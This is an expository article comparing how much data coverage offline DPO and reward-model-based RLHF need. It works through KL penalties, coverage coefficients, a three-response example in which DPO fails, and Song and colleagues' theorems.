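# How much data coverage offline DPO and reward-based RLHF need

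## Two ways to learn from preferences, and what coverage means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO) both train a language model on human judgments about which of two responses is better. Both normally start from a model that has already been trained on examples of good responses, called supervised fine-tuning, and both can use the same fixed set of comparisons. RLHF first fits a reward model, which scores responses, to the comparisons. It then samples new responses from the language model and trains it to score well on them, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. DPO adjusts the language model's probabilities for the compared responses in a single stage, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

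In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO from the same objective that RLHF maximizes, and some early work treated the two methods as equivalent. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) then proved that DPO is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover every policy, while RLHF can work with less coverage. Both methods aim at the same policy and learn from the same comparisons. To see why DPO still needs better data, we have to know exactly what each method computes and what it means for data to cover a policy.

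### Prompts, responses and comparisons

A prompt $x$ is the text a user supplies, and a response $y$ is the text the model returns. A policy $\pi$ gives each response a probability $\pi(y\mid x)$ for a given prompt; here every policy is a language model. The model generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but most of the theory treats the whole response as a single choice. Song and colleagues consider this simplification reasonable because nothing happens between tokens except that the text gets longer.

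The model before preference training is the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the usual theoretical setup, it also generates the data. It produces two responses to each prompt, and a person chooses the preferred response, $y^+$, over the rejected one, $y^-$. In practice, developers often reuse public comparisons, and the model that generated those responses may not be available. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune on the preferred responses so that the reference policy at least resembles the source of the data.

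The Bradley–Terry model links these choices to quality. It assumes a true reward $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody observes, and sets the chance that one response beats another to

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1)-r^*(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards have an even chance of being preferred, while a lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The assumption rules out cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. These chances depend only on differences in reward, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Comparisons therefore give no information about the absolute level of reward, and DPO's derivation depends on this.

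### One objective, two procedures

RLHF begins by choosing, from some class of reward functions, the one that makes the observed choices most probable. In practice this means minimizing the average of $-\log\sigma(\hat r(x,y^+)-\hat r(x,y^-))$ over the dataset. The target of the second stage is the regularized value, the expected true reward minus a penalty for leaving the reference policy:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

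averaged over prompts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Since $r^*$ is unknown, RLHF puts the fitted $\hat r$ in its place. Not every analysis uses this yardstick. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, judge a policy by its expected reward alone, with no penalty, and a theorem about raw reward need not carry over to the regularized value.

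The regularized value has a maximizer that one can write down. Take any reward function $r$ and a single prompt, and define

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum that makes the probabilities add to one. A line of algebra turns the objective into $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r)$. Only the second term depends on $\pi$, and a KL divergence is never negative and vanishes only when the two distributions coincide, so the best policy is $\pi_r$ itself. It is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled. A response with a reward 2 higher than another's gains on it by a factor of about 7 when $\beta=1$, and by a factor of about 500 million when $\beta=0.1$.

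Computing $Z(x)$ would take a sum over all possible responses. RLHF avoids the sum by approximating the optimum with reinforcement learning, usually an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which repeatedly samples responses from the current policy, scores them and shifts probability toward the ones that score well. Rafailov and colleagues took a different way round. They solved the formula for the reward:

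$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The awkward term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry model. What remains is a loss that contains only policies:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

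The fraction $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the density ratio of a response, and $\beta$ times its logarithm is the policy's implicit reward. The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the implicit reward in place of $\hat r$. Each gradient step raises the log probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones and gives the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly.

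Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function has an implicit-reward form, up to a constant for each prompt. Fitting a policy instead of a reward model therefore loses no generality, as long as the policy class is rich enough. But the result relates a reward function to the policy that exactly optimizes it. With a finite dataset, the comparisons may determine the rewards of some responses but not others. The DPO loss only has terms for responses in the dataset. Training affects the probability of any other response only indirectly, because probabilities must add to one and because changing a network's parameters changes the probabilities of many responses at once.

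### Which samples the KL penalty needs

The penalty in the regularized value is the reverse KL, and swapping the two policies gives the forward KL:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right].$$

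The reverse KL is an average over responses that the trained policy itself produces; the forward KL is an average over responses that the reference policy produces. A small case shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, the reference policy gives them probabilities (0.6, 0.39, 0.01), and a target policy gives them (0.9, 0.1, 0). The reverse KL is about 0.23 (with natural logarithms). The third response adds nothing to it, since the target never produces that response. The forward KL is infinite, because the reference policy does produce the third response once in a hundred times and the target makes it impossible. (With finite rewards the true optimum would leave the third response a sliver of probability. Zero keeps the arithmetic short.)

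Song and colleagues stress that samples from the reference policy are enough to estimate the forward KL, but estimating the reverse KL requires samples from the trained policy, with new ones drawn as that policy changes during training. These samples need no human labels, but generating them takes compute. RLHF generates them at every step of its second stage. DPO generates none, and it evaluates the log density ratios in its loss only on the responses in the dataset.

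One could try to estimate the reverse KL from old samples by importance sampling, which weights each sample by its density ratio. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025), a survey of the theory of learning from fixed datasets, describes the limits of this method for estimating a policy's reward. The estimate is unbiased only if the data-collecting policy gives some probability to everything the new policy might do, and the error bound for a single choice grows with the square root of the largest density ratio. The same difficulty arises for the KL term, so avoiding fresh samples this way still depends on how well the reference policy covers the trained one.

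### What it means for data to cover a policy

A reward model that fits the comparisons well has a low average squared error on responses like those in the data. This average is called the in-distribution error. (Strictly, the comparisons control errors in reward differences, because they can't determine the absolute level of the rewards.) The model can be much less accurate when training moves the policy toward responses that are rare in the data. Suppose a reward model is off by 1 on the third response above and exact on the other two. Its in-distribution error is 0.01. For a policy that always gives the third response, the average squared error is 1, a hundred times as large. Jiang and Xie state that, in general, the average squared error under a policy is at most the in-distribution error times that policy's largest density ratio.

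Coverage conditions put a bound on the ratio, and they differ in which policies must obey it. The strictest is global coverage, which requires a constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ such that

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

for every policy, every response and every prompt that can occur. All-policy coverage is the same demand over a chosen class of policies, for instance those that a particular network can represent. Local coverage, which Song and colleagues use for RLHF, applies only to policies whose reverse KL from the reference policy is at most some $\varepsilon$. Its constant $C_\varepsilon$ grows with $\varepsilon$ and never exceeds $C_{\text{glo}}$.

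Single-policy coverage, also called single-policy concentrability, concerns one policy, usually the optimal one. It comes in two forms:

$$C^\pi_\infty=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

with the average also running over prompts. Huang and colleagues use the average form, which can never be larger than the maximum. It is enough for many purposes because of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the error in a policy's estimated expected reward is at most the square root of $C^\pi$ times the in-distribution error.

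In the three-response case, the target's density ratios are 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, 0.1/0.39 ≈ 0.26, and 0. Its single-policy coefficient is 1.5 in the maximum form and 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.26 ≈ 1.38 in the average form. The global coefficient is 100, because a policy that always gives the third response has a density ratio of 1/0.01. Data from this reference policy are thus nearly as good as the target's own samples for judging the target, but very poor for judging a policy that mostly gives the third response.

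Local coverage falls in between. Policies with a reverse KL of at most 0.23, the same as the target's, can give the third response a probability of at most about 13%, so the local coefficient is about 13. The coefficient reaches 100 only when the limit on reverse KL is raised to about 4.6. The two single-policy forms also differ when a policy departs from the reference policy only on a rare response. For probabilities of (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), the maximum is 5 and the average is about 1.16.

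### How large the coefficients get

The global coefficient in the example is as small as 100 only because there are so few responses. If a prompt has $N$ possible responses, their reference probabilities add to one, so at least one of them is no larger than $1/N$. A policy that always gives that response has a density ratio of at least $N$. The global coefficient is therefore at least $N$, and it equals $N$ only when the reference policy gives every response the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers exactly 53 tokens long, there are $50{,}000^{53}$ responses, or about $10^{249}$. A bound on the number of comparisons that is proportional to a number this large gives no useful guarantee.

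Jiang and Xie give the same lower bound for a decision problem shaped like a branching tree, where each path is a separate policy. For any dataset, the coefficient for covering all the paths is at least the number of paths. Token-by-token generation by a language model has this tree structure. The coverage requirement can be weaker if the policy class is much smaller than the set of all policies, or if responses share features, so that data about some responses are informative about others.

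The local coefficient can also be very large. Song and colleagues note that any policy with a finite reverse KL has a finite largest density ratio, so in that sense local coverage always holds, but the ratio can be as large as $e^{\varepsilon/\pi(y\mid x)}$. If the reverse KL is limited to 0.5 and a policy gives some response a probability of 1%, the density ratio for that response can reach $e^{50}$, about $5\times10^{21}$. The limit allows this because reverse KL is an average over the policy's own samples, which gives such a rare response little weight. In effect, local coverage therefore assumes that $C_\varepsilon$ is reasonably small, which depends on the reference policy.

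### Coverage before DPO

Coverage conditions are older than preference training. In *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, Munos and Szepesvári (2008) studied decision problems that run over many steps. Their algorithm repeatedly fits an estimate of the long-run reward available from each state, using states sampled from a distribution $\mu$. Errors in one round carry into the next, so they needed a condition under which small average errors under $\mu$ stay small in the states a policy reaches. They let $c(m)$ be the largest factor by which any sequence of $m$ policies can make a state more likely than it is under $\mu$, and required a discounted average of these factors to be finite. This condition is as broad as global coverage because it considers every sequence of policies. They also considered a stricter bound on single transitions, which they credit to Munos (2003). Both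 conditions were used with a simulator that could produce a next state for any state and action, which offline reinforcement learning lacks because it works from a fixed dataset.

Work on the offline problem showed that covering every policy is often unnecessary. Jiang and Xie explain why with a choice among several options, each with an average reward estimated from the data. Picking the option with the highest estimate is risky, because an option with two trials may look best by luck. That rule is safe only if the data contain enough trials of every option. The alternative is pessimism: give each option $a$ a lower confidence bound $R^-(a)$ and pick the option $\hat a$ with the highest bound. If the bounds are valid and $a^*$ is truly the best option, then

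$$R(\hat a)\ \ge\ R^-(\hat a)\ \ge\ R^-(a^*),$$

so the loss from choosing $\hat a$ is at most $R(a^*)-R^-(a^*)$. That is the uncertainty about the best option alone, and it is small whenever the data cover that one option well. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) builds a framework on this idea, with a coefficient that compares the data-collecting policy with an expert policy only. Its lower-confidence-bound algorithm has an error that shrinks like $1/N$ in the number of samples when the data are nearly all expert behavior, against the usual $1/\sqrt N$.

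Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, applied pessimism to preference data, for rewards that are linear in known features. The obvious procedure is to fit the reward by maximum likelihood and then choose the action with the highest fitted reward. They constructed a four-action problem in which this procedure's expected loss stays at 0.1 or more, however many comparisons it receives. On the same problem, the loss of a pessimistic version shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ comparisons. The failing procedure has no KL penalty, so this result does not prove that RLHF as practiced fails. Zhu and colleagues present their analysis as a rationale for penalties that keep a policy close to its starting point. Huang and colleagues disagree in part, arguing that a KL penalty is too weak to count as pessimism.

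*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) removed the restriction to linear rewards. Its algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the comparisons almost as well as the best-fitting one, then looks for the policy that does best under the least favorable of these functions. It measures a policy's reward relative to a fixed distribution of responses, since comparisons give information only about differences in reward. The guarantee holds against any target policy that the data cover. Its coverage coefficient compares the error in the target's estimated advantage with the error on the data pairs, and with a suitable choice of the fixed distribution it is at most the square root of the target's largest density ratio. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the search over policies and reward functions is computationally hard in general,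 and they offer a relaxed version for practical use.

They also proved that learning from preference data requires coverage of whole sequences of choices. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step, it can be enough to cover the individual states and actions that the target policy visits. When the data compare complete sequences, bounded coverage at each step can leave a loss that no amount of data removes. The gap between the two requirements grows exponentially with sequence length. If a target policy gives each token of a 200-token answer 1.1 times the probability that the reference policy gives it, the density ratio is 1.1 at every step but about 190 million for the whole answer.

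*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives a guarantee for preference data that depends on single-policy coverage of states and actions instead of whole sequences. The guarantee also depends on constants for how well preferences identify the reward and how returns concentrate. Given the lower bound from Zhan and colleagues, these extra conditions are presumably much of the reason that covering states and actions is enough.

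## A three-response example in which DPO fails

Pessimistic algorithms can work when the data cover only the target policy, but DPO is not pessimistic. Song and colleagues proved that, without global coverage, a policy can closely match the true rewards on the data and still have a regularized value of minus infinity. Their proof uses only one prompt and three responses, A, B and C.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, had already published a simpler example of this kind. Their reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the dataset holds a single comparison, in which A beats B. If a policy gives A probability $a$ and B probability $b$, its DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum of zero whenever $b=0$ and $a$ is positive. The policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) therefore minimizes the loss, even though it produces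 C 90% of the time and C never appears in the dataset. RLHF can't return this policy, because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, and C's reference probability is zero. More generally, Xu and colleagues showed that any policy RLHF obtains from a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF can't produce every policy that does.

Song and colleagues object that this example depends on a very badly learned reward. A policy that never gives B has an implicit reward of minus infinity for B, and under the Bradley–Terry model A is certain to beat B only if A's reward is infinitely higher. With bounded rewards and noisy labels, a nearly correct implicit reward might be enough to make DPO safe, so Song and colleagues assume one and ask what can still go wrong.

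### A premise that favors DPO

The premise is that the implicit reward has a small in-distribution error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)-r^*(x,y)\right)^2\right]\le\varepsilon.$$

(Song and colleagues put $Z(x)$ in the denominator of the fraction, but the argument needs it in the numerator, as here. When $Z=1$ the two versions agree.)

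Comparisons can't provide this, because they leave one constant per prompt undetermined. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), notes that knowing the reward of one response beforehand would determine the constant. In their formal proof, Song and colleagues give DPO the correct constant anyway, by fixing $Z(x)$ at its value for the optimal policy.

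Their Proposition 4.1 is that whenever the reference policy lacks global coverage, some policy meets this premise and has $J_\beta(\pi)=-\infty$. With finitely many prompts and responses, global coverage fails only if the reference policy gives some response a probability of exactly zero.

### The calculation

Let $\beta=1$ and let the reference policy be (0.5, 0.5, 0) again. Suppose the true rewards of A and B are $\log 1.5\approx0.405$ and $\log 0.5\approx-0.693$, and C has any finite reward. Multiplying the reference probabilities of A and B by 1.5 and 0.5 gives the optimal policy (0.75, 0.25, 0), which sums to one, so $Z=1$. People prefer A to B 75% of the time.

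Now suppose the allowed error is $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the implicit rewards of A and B each fall by 0.1. The squared error is 0.01 on both responses, so the premise holds. But lowering a log probability by 0.1 multiplies the probability by $e^{-0.1}\approx0.905$, so A and B together now have only 0.905 of the total probability. The remaining 0.095 must go to C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
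| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| True reward | 0.405 | −0.693 | any finite value |
| Optimal policy | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Policy with both implicit rewards 0.1 too low | 0.679 | 0.226 | 0.095 |

The reverse KL of the last policy contains the term $0.095\log(0.095/0)$, which is infinite, so the regularized value is minus infinity for any finite reward. A smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't remove the problem, because C's probability is $1-e^{-\sqrt\varepsilon/\beta}$, which is positive for every positive $\varepsilon$. A smaller $\beta$ makes this probability larger. At $\beta=0.1$, the same error of 0.1 in the implicit reward divides the probabilities of A and B by $e$, and C gets 63%.

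The bad policy also exactly minimizes the expected DPO loss. The loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is still $\log 3$ because both fell by the same amount. Every policy of the form $(0.75t,\,0.25t,\,1-t)$ with $0<t\le1$ therefore has the same loss as the optimum. The premise keeps $t$ near one in this example, but the loss is the same at $t=0.1$ as at $t=1$.

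Collecting more comparisons of A and B doesn't help either. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) finds that, even with infinitely many comparisons, a policy can minimize the loss by following the optimum on the covered responses and any other policy on the rest. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. One can start from any minimizer, shrink the probabilities of all covered responses by a common factor, distribute the freed probability among the uncovered responses in any way, and still have a minimizer.

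The same argument applies to identity preference optimization (IPO), another offline method. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that pulls the gap between the two log density ratios toward $1/(2\beta)$. In Proposition 4.2, Song and colleagues assume that IPO finds an exact minimizer of its expected loss. Because the data cover only A and B, the loss determines only the ratio of their probabilities, so some minimizers again give C positive probability and have an infinite reverse KL. Song and colleagues conjecture that other offline methods based on preferred and rejected pairs have the same weakness.

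### Global coverage is enough

Conversely, if global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ and the implicit reward meets the premise, then the DPO policy's regularized value is within a constant times $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ of the optimum (Theorem 4.1).

For the proof, write $\hat\pi$ for the DPO policy, $\hat r$ for its implicit reward, and $\hat J$ for the regularized value with $\hat r$ in place of $r^*$. The policy $\hat\pi$ maximizes $\hat J$, however well or badly training went, because the implicit reward of a policy is by definition the reward for which that policy is optimal. Now add and subtract $\hat J$ for both policies:

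$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^*)-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big].$$

The middle bracket is at most zero. In each of the others the KL penalties cancel, which leaves only the reward error $e(x,y)=r^*(x,y)-\hat r(x,y)$:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\mathbb{E}_{y_1\sim\pi^*,\;y_2\sim\hat\pi}\big[e(x,y_1)-e(x,y_2)\big].$$

An average is never larger than the square root of the average square, so it is enough to bound the average of $d^2$, where $d=e(x,y_1)-e(x,y_2)$. At this point the responses come from $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$, but the premise concerns responses from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The change of measure connects them. For a single prompt,

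$$\sum_{y_1,y_2}\pi^*(y_1)\,\hat\pi(y_2)\,d^2=\sum_{y_1,y_2}\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}\,\frac{\hat\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\,d^2\le C_{\text{glo}}^2\;\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[d^2\big].$$

For two independent draws from the reference policy, the average of $d^2$ is twice the variance of $e$, and so at most $2\varepsilon$ over all prompts. Taking the square root gives

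$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt2\;C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}.$$

This argument fails in the example at the change of measure, where the density ratio of C is 0.095/0. Covering the optimal policy $\pi^*$ isn't enough here, because the proof must also bound the density ratio of $\hat\pi$, the policy DPO returns, and nobody knows in advance which policy that will be.

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt doesn't change $d$, so the theorem requires only accurate reward differences, which comparisons can supply. Song and colleagues quote a bound on the average of $d^2$ when the learner chooses from a finite class $\mathcal R$ of reward functions using $N$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this average is at most a constant times $\kappa^2\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)/N$. The factor $\kappa$ depends on the curvature of the sigmoid and grows when rewards are so far apart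 that one response nearly always wins. DPO's shortfall then shrinks like $C_{\text{glo}}/\sqrt N$.

The bound can depend less strongly on $C_{\text{glo}}$. Bounding the average errors under $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ separately, instead of as a pair, introduces only one density ratio each time and gives $2\sqrt{C_{\text{glo}}\,\varepsilon}$. If the reference policy gives each of three responses probability 1/3, $C_{\text{glo}}$ is 3, and with an error of 0.01 the shortfall is at most 0.42 by the original argument and 0.35 by this one.

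### Models that give every response some probability

A language model computes the probability of each token with a softmax, which never gives exactly zero. Every response therefore has a positive reference probability, so global coverage holds with an enormous constant and Proposition 4.1 doesn't literally apply. We can redo the calculation with a tiny reference probability for C, say $10^{-20}$, and keep the trained policy at (0.679, 0.226, 0.095).

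The premise still holds for practical purposes. The implicit reward of C is now $\log(0.095/10^{-20})\approx43.7$, which is absurd, but the error on C adds only about $2\times10^{-17}$ to the in-distribution error. The reverse KL is

$$0.679\log\frac{0.679}{0.5}+0.226\log\frac{0.226}{0.5}+0.095\log\frac{0.095}{10^{-20}}\approx0.21-0.18+4.16\approx4.2.$$

If C has a true reward of zero, the policy's regularized value is about −4.1, compared with 0 for the optimum and −0.14 for the reference policy, which has had no preference training. The value is now finite, but the policy is still far worse than the reference policy.

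This calculation also shows how loose Theorem 4.1 becomes when coverage is poor. With $C_{\text{glo}}=10^{20}$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, it bounds the shortfall by about $10^{19}$, and the sharper version by $2\times10^9$. Under global coverage, however, every policy's reverse KL is at most $\log C_{\text{glo}}$, which is about 46 here. If true rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, then every policy, trained or not, falls short by at most $2R+\beta\log C_{\text{glo}}$. A language model's regularized value can therefore never be minus infinity, and the theorem improves on this bound only when the error is extremely small or $C_{\text{glo}}$ is modest.

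The uncovered response doesn't have to be as rare as $10^{-20}$. In an appendix about the forward KL, Song and colleagues consider a response with reference probability $1/n^4$ whose implicit reward is too high by $n$, while the implicit reward is exact everywhere else. Here they let $Z(x)$ be the policy's own normalizing constant, so the premise holds only up to a constant for each prompt. The in-distribution error is $1/n^2$, and the forward KL is at least roughly $n/\beta-4\log n$, which grows without limit. For $n=10$ and $\beta=1$, the reference policy gives the response once in 10,000 samples and the in-distribution error is 0.01. If all true rewards are equal, the DPO policy gives that response 69% of the time. (Huang and colleagues build a four-response example with full support, which belongs with their remedy for DPO.)

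Some papers rule out such policies by assumption. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes the failure under partial coverage and gives a guarantee for DPO that assumes its implicit reward is bounded. This assumption excludes any policy that leaves the support of the reference policy, because such a policy has an infinite implicit reward somewhere. A bound of 5 would also exclude the policy in the last calculation, whose implicit reward for C is 43.7. Nothing in the DPO loss enforces the bound. RLHF's guarantee relies on a similar bound, but the developer can enforce that one by clipping the reward model's output.

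### Whether training finds the bad policy

Proposition 4.1 is about which policies are compatible with a small error. It doesn't imply that gradient descent will reach one of them, and Song and colleagues say that their analysis doesn't cover optimization.

In the three-response problem, simple gradient descent starting from the reference policy never goes near the bad minimizers. Suppose the policy is a softmax over a separate score for each response, and the reference policy gives C probability $10^{-20}$. Every step on the expected DPO loss raises A's score by as much as it lowers B's, and leaves C's score unchanged. Training converges when A's score has risen by half of $\log 3$ and B's has fallen by the same amount. The probabilities of A, B and C are then 0.75, 0.25 and about $0.87\times10^{-20}$.

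Kim and colleagues similarly prove that one gradient step leaves the probability of any response outside the data unchanged. Their formula has no terms that link one response to another, so it ignores both the rescaling in a softmax and the parameters that responses share in a neural network. If the reference policy had given A 0.1 and B 0.9, with the same rewards, rescaling alone would have raised C's probability by 44% during training. That increase is harmless when C starts at $10^{-20}$, but not when uncovered responses start with a large share of the probability.

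Two small experiments are of this second type. Xu and colleagues trained a small network on eight prompts with eight possible responses each, using comparisons that covered only some of them. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. This response was not rare to begin with, since an even split would give each response 0.125. Song and colleagues used 500 unrelated responses and 10,000 comparisons drawn only from the first 250. During DPO training, the average probability of the other 250 responses rose, although their rewards were random and the data contained no information about them.

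In language models, the probabilities of related responses tend to change together. When Kim and colleagues took one gradient step on a single comparison, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as expected. Most other responses hardly changed in probability, but one similar in meaning to the preferred response became noticeably more likely. With a full batch of comparisons, many of the preferred responses became less likely. Other researchers have often seen preferred and rejected responses both become less likely during DPO training, in which case the lost probability must go to responses outside those pairs. Whether this is good or bad depends on how the model generalizes to those responses, so the three-response example shows how DPO can fail but is a poor basis for predicting the result of a particular run.

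### What "DPO equals RLHF" requires

By DPO's derivation, a policy is the RLHF optimum if its implicit reward differs from the true reward only by a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. In the example, the implicit rewards of A and B are both 0.1 too low, but C's error is different.

Song and colleagues point out that the usual claim of equivalence assumes this kind of accuracy at every response. Supervised learning normally guarantees only a small average error on the distribution that produced the data, so errors can be arbitrarily large on responses that the distribution almost never produces. Two procedures can therefore have the same ideal solution but different guarantees when the solution is only approximately right.

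Equivalence can also fail because the two methods search different classes of functions. RLHF's reward model may be able to represent rewards that no policy in DPO's class can express implicitly. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) constructs a problem in which this larger reward class lets RLHF beat DPO, whose best fit is a uniform policy. In a second problem, RLHF fits the comparisons better than DPO but ends up with a worse policy. This difference in function classes is unrelated to coverage and doesn't consistently favor either method.

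In May 2026, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, proposed a separate condition on the reference policy. For every pair in the data, they require

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}>-\frac{r^*(x,y^+)-r^*(x,y^-)}{\beta}.$$

The condition allows the reference policy to favor the rejected response, but not by so much that the reward can't reverse the order. When the condition fails, the RLHF optimum itself gives the rejected response at least as much probability as the preferred one. For example, with $\beta=1$ and our rewards for A and B, a reference policy that gives them probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 leads to an optimum of 0.25 and 0.75, although people prefer A three times out of four.

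Yang and colleagues found that 45.5% of pairs violate the condition for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model, at $\beta=0.1$. The reward term on the right averages only 0.20 in size, while the log ratio on the left has a standard deviation of about 47. Much of this spread presumably comes from differences in response length, since the log probabilities are for whole responses.

Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF optimize equivalent objectives if and only if the condition holds for all the data. The "only if" half is doubtful. They acknowledge in an appendix that the substitution behind DPO is valid whether or not the condition holds. Their proof shows that making $y^+$ still more likely relative to $y^-$ lowers the DPO loss below its value at the RLHF optimum. This works because the proof includes only labels in which $y^+$ wins, and with such labels the same step lowers the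 loss for every pair, including pairs that satisfy the condition. Under the Bradley–Terry model, which the other half of the proof uses, $y^-$ sometimes wins too. The expected DPO loss is then lowest when the implicit rewards differ by exactly the true gap. For the (0.1, 0.9) reference policy, that gives (0.25, 0.75), the same as RLHF.

We can use the condition to determine when the common optimum ranks a pair the way people do. Yang and colleagues also deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses, and DPO then did much less well than their own method, which adds a margin to the DPO loss. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chat responses, DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 15% to 17%, compared with 24% to 28% for their method. They ran no RLHF baseline in that test, so it can't show that DPO and RLHF differ when the condition fails. The condition also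 doesn't protect against poor coverage. In the three-response example, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, so the condition easily holds for the pair in which A is preferred, but DPO can still give C any probability below one.

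## Why RLHF with a bounded reward model needs less coverage

The proof for DPO needs global coverage because it must bound the density ratio of whichever policy training returns, and the DPO loss does not confine that policy to a known set. Song and colleagues show that RLHF does confine it if the learned reward is bounded. They also assume (Assumption 4.4) that some constant $R'$ satisfies $|\hat r(x,y)|\le R'$ for every reward model in the class, every prompt and every response, including responses that never appear in the data.

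### The bound on the reverse KL

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that RLHF returns. It maximizes the learned reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL. The reference policy is one of the candidates, and its own reverse KL is zero, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\hat\pi}[\hat r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\hat r(x,y)].$$

Two averages of $\hat r$ can differ by at most $2R'$. Rearranging gives Lemma 4.1:

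$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}.$$

With $R'=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the limit is 20 nats (the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural). For scale, a policy that always gives the same response has a reverse KL of 20 nats if the reference policy gives that response about twice in a billion samples.

Song and colleagues derive the lemma from the formula for the exact optimum. The comparison with the reference policy is slightly more general because it works for any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the learned objective. It also shows that the reverse KL is at most the gap between the highest learned reward and the reference policy's average learned reward, divided by $\beta$, so the reward's upper bound matters more than its lower bound.

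### From the lemma to the guarantee

If the learned reward has an in-distribution error of at most $\varepsilon$, RLHF's regularized value falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times $C_{\text{loc}}\sqrt\varepsilon$ (Theorem 4.2). Here $C_{\text{loc}}$ is the local coverage coefficient at radius $2R'/\beta$.

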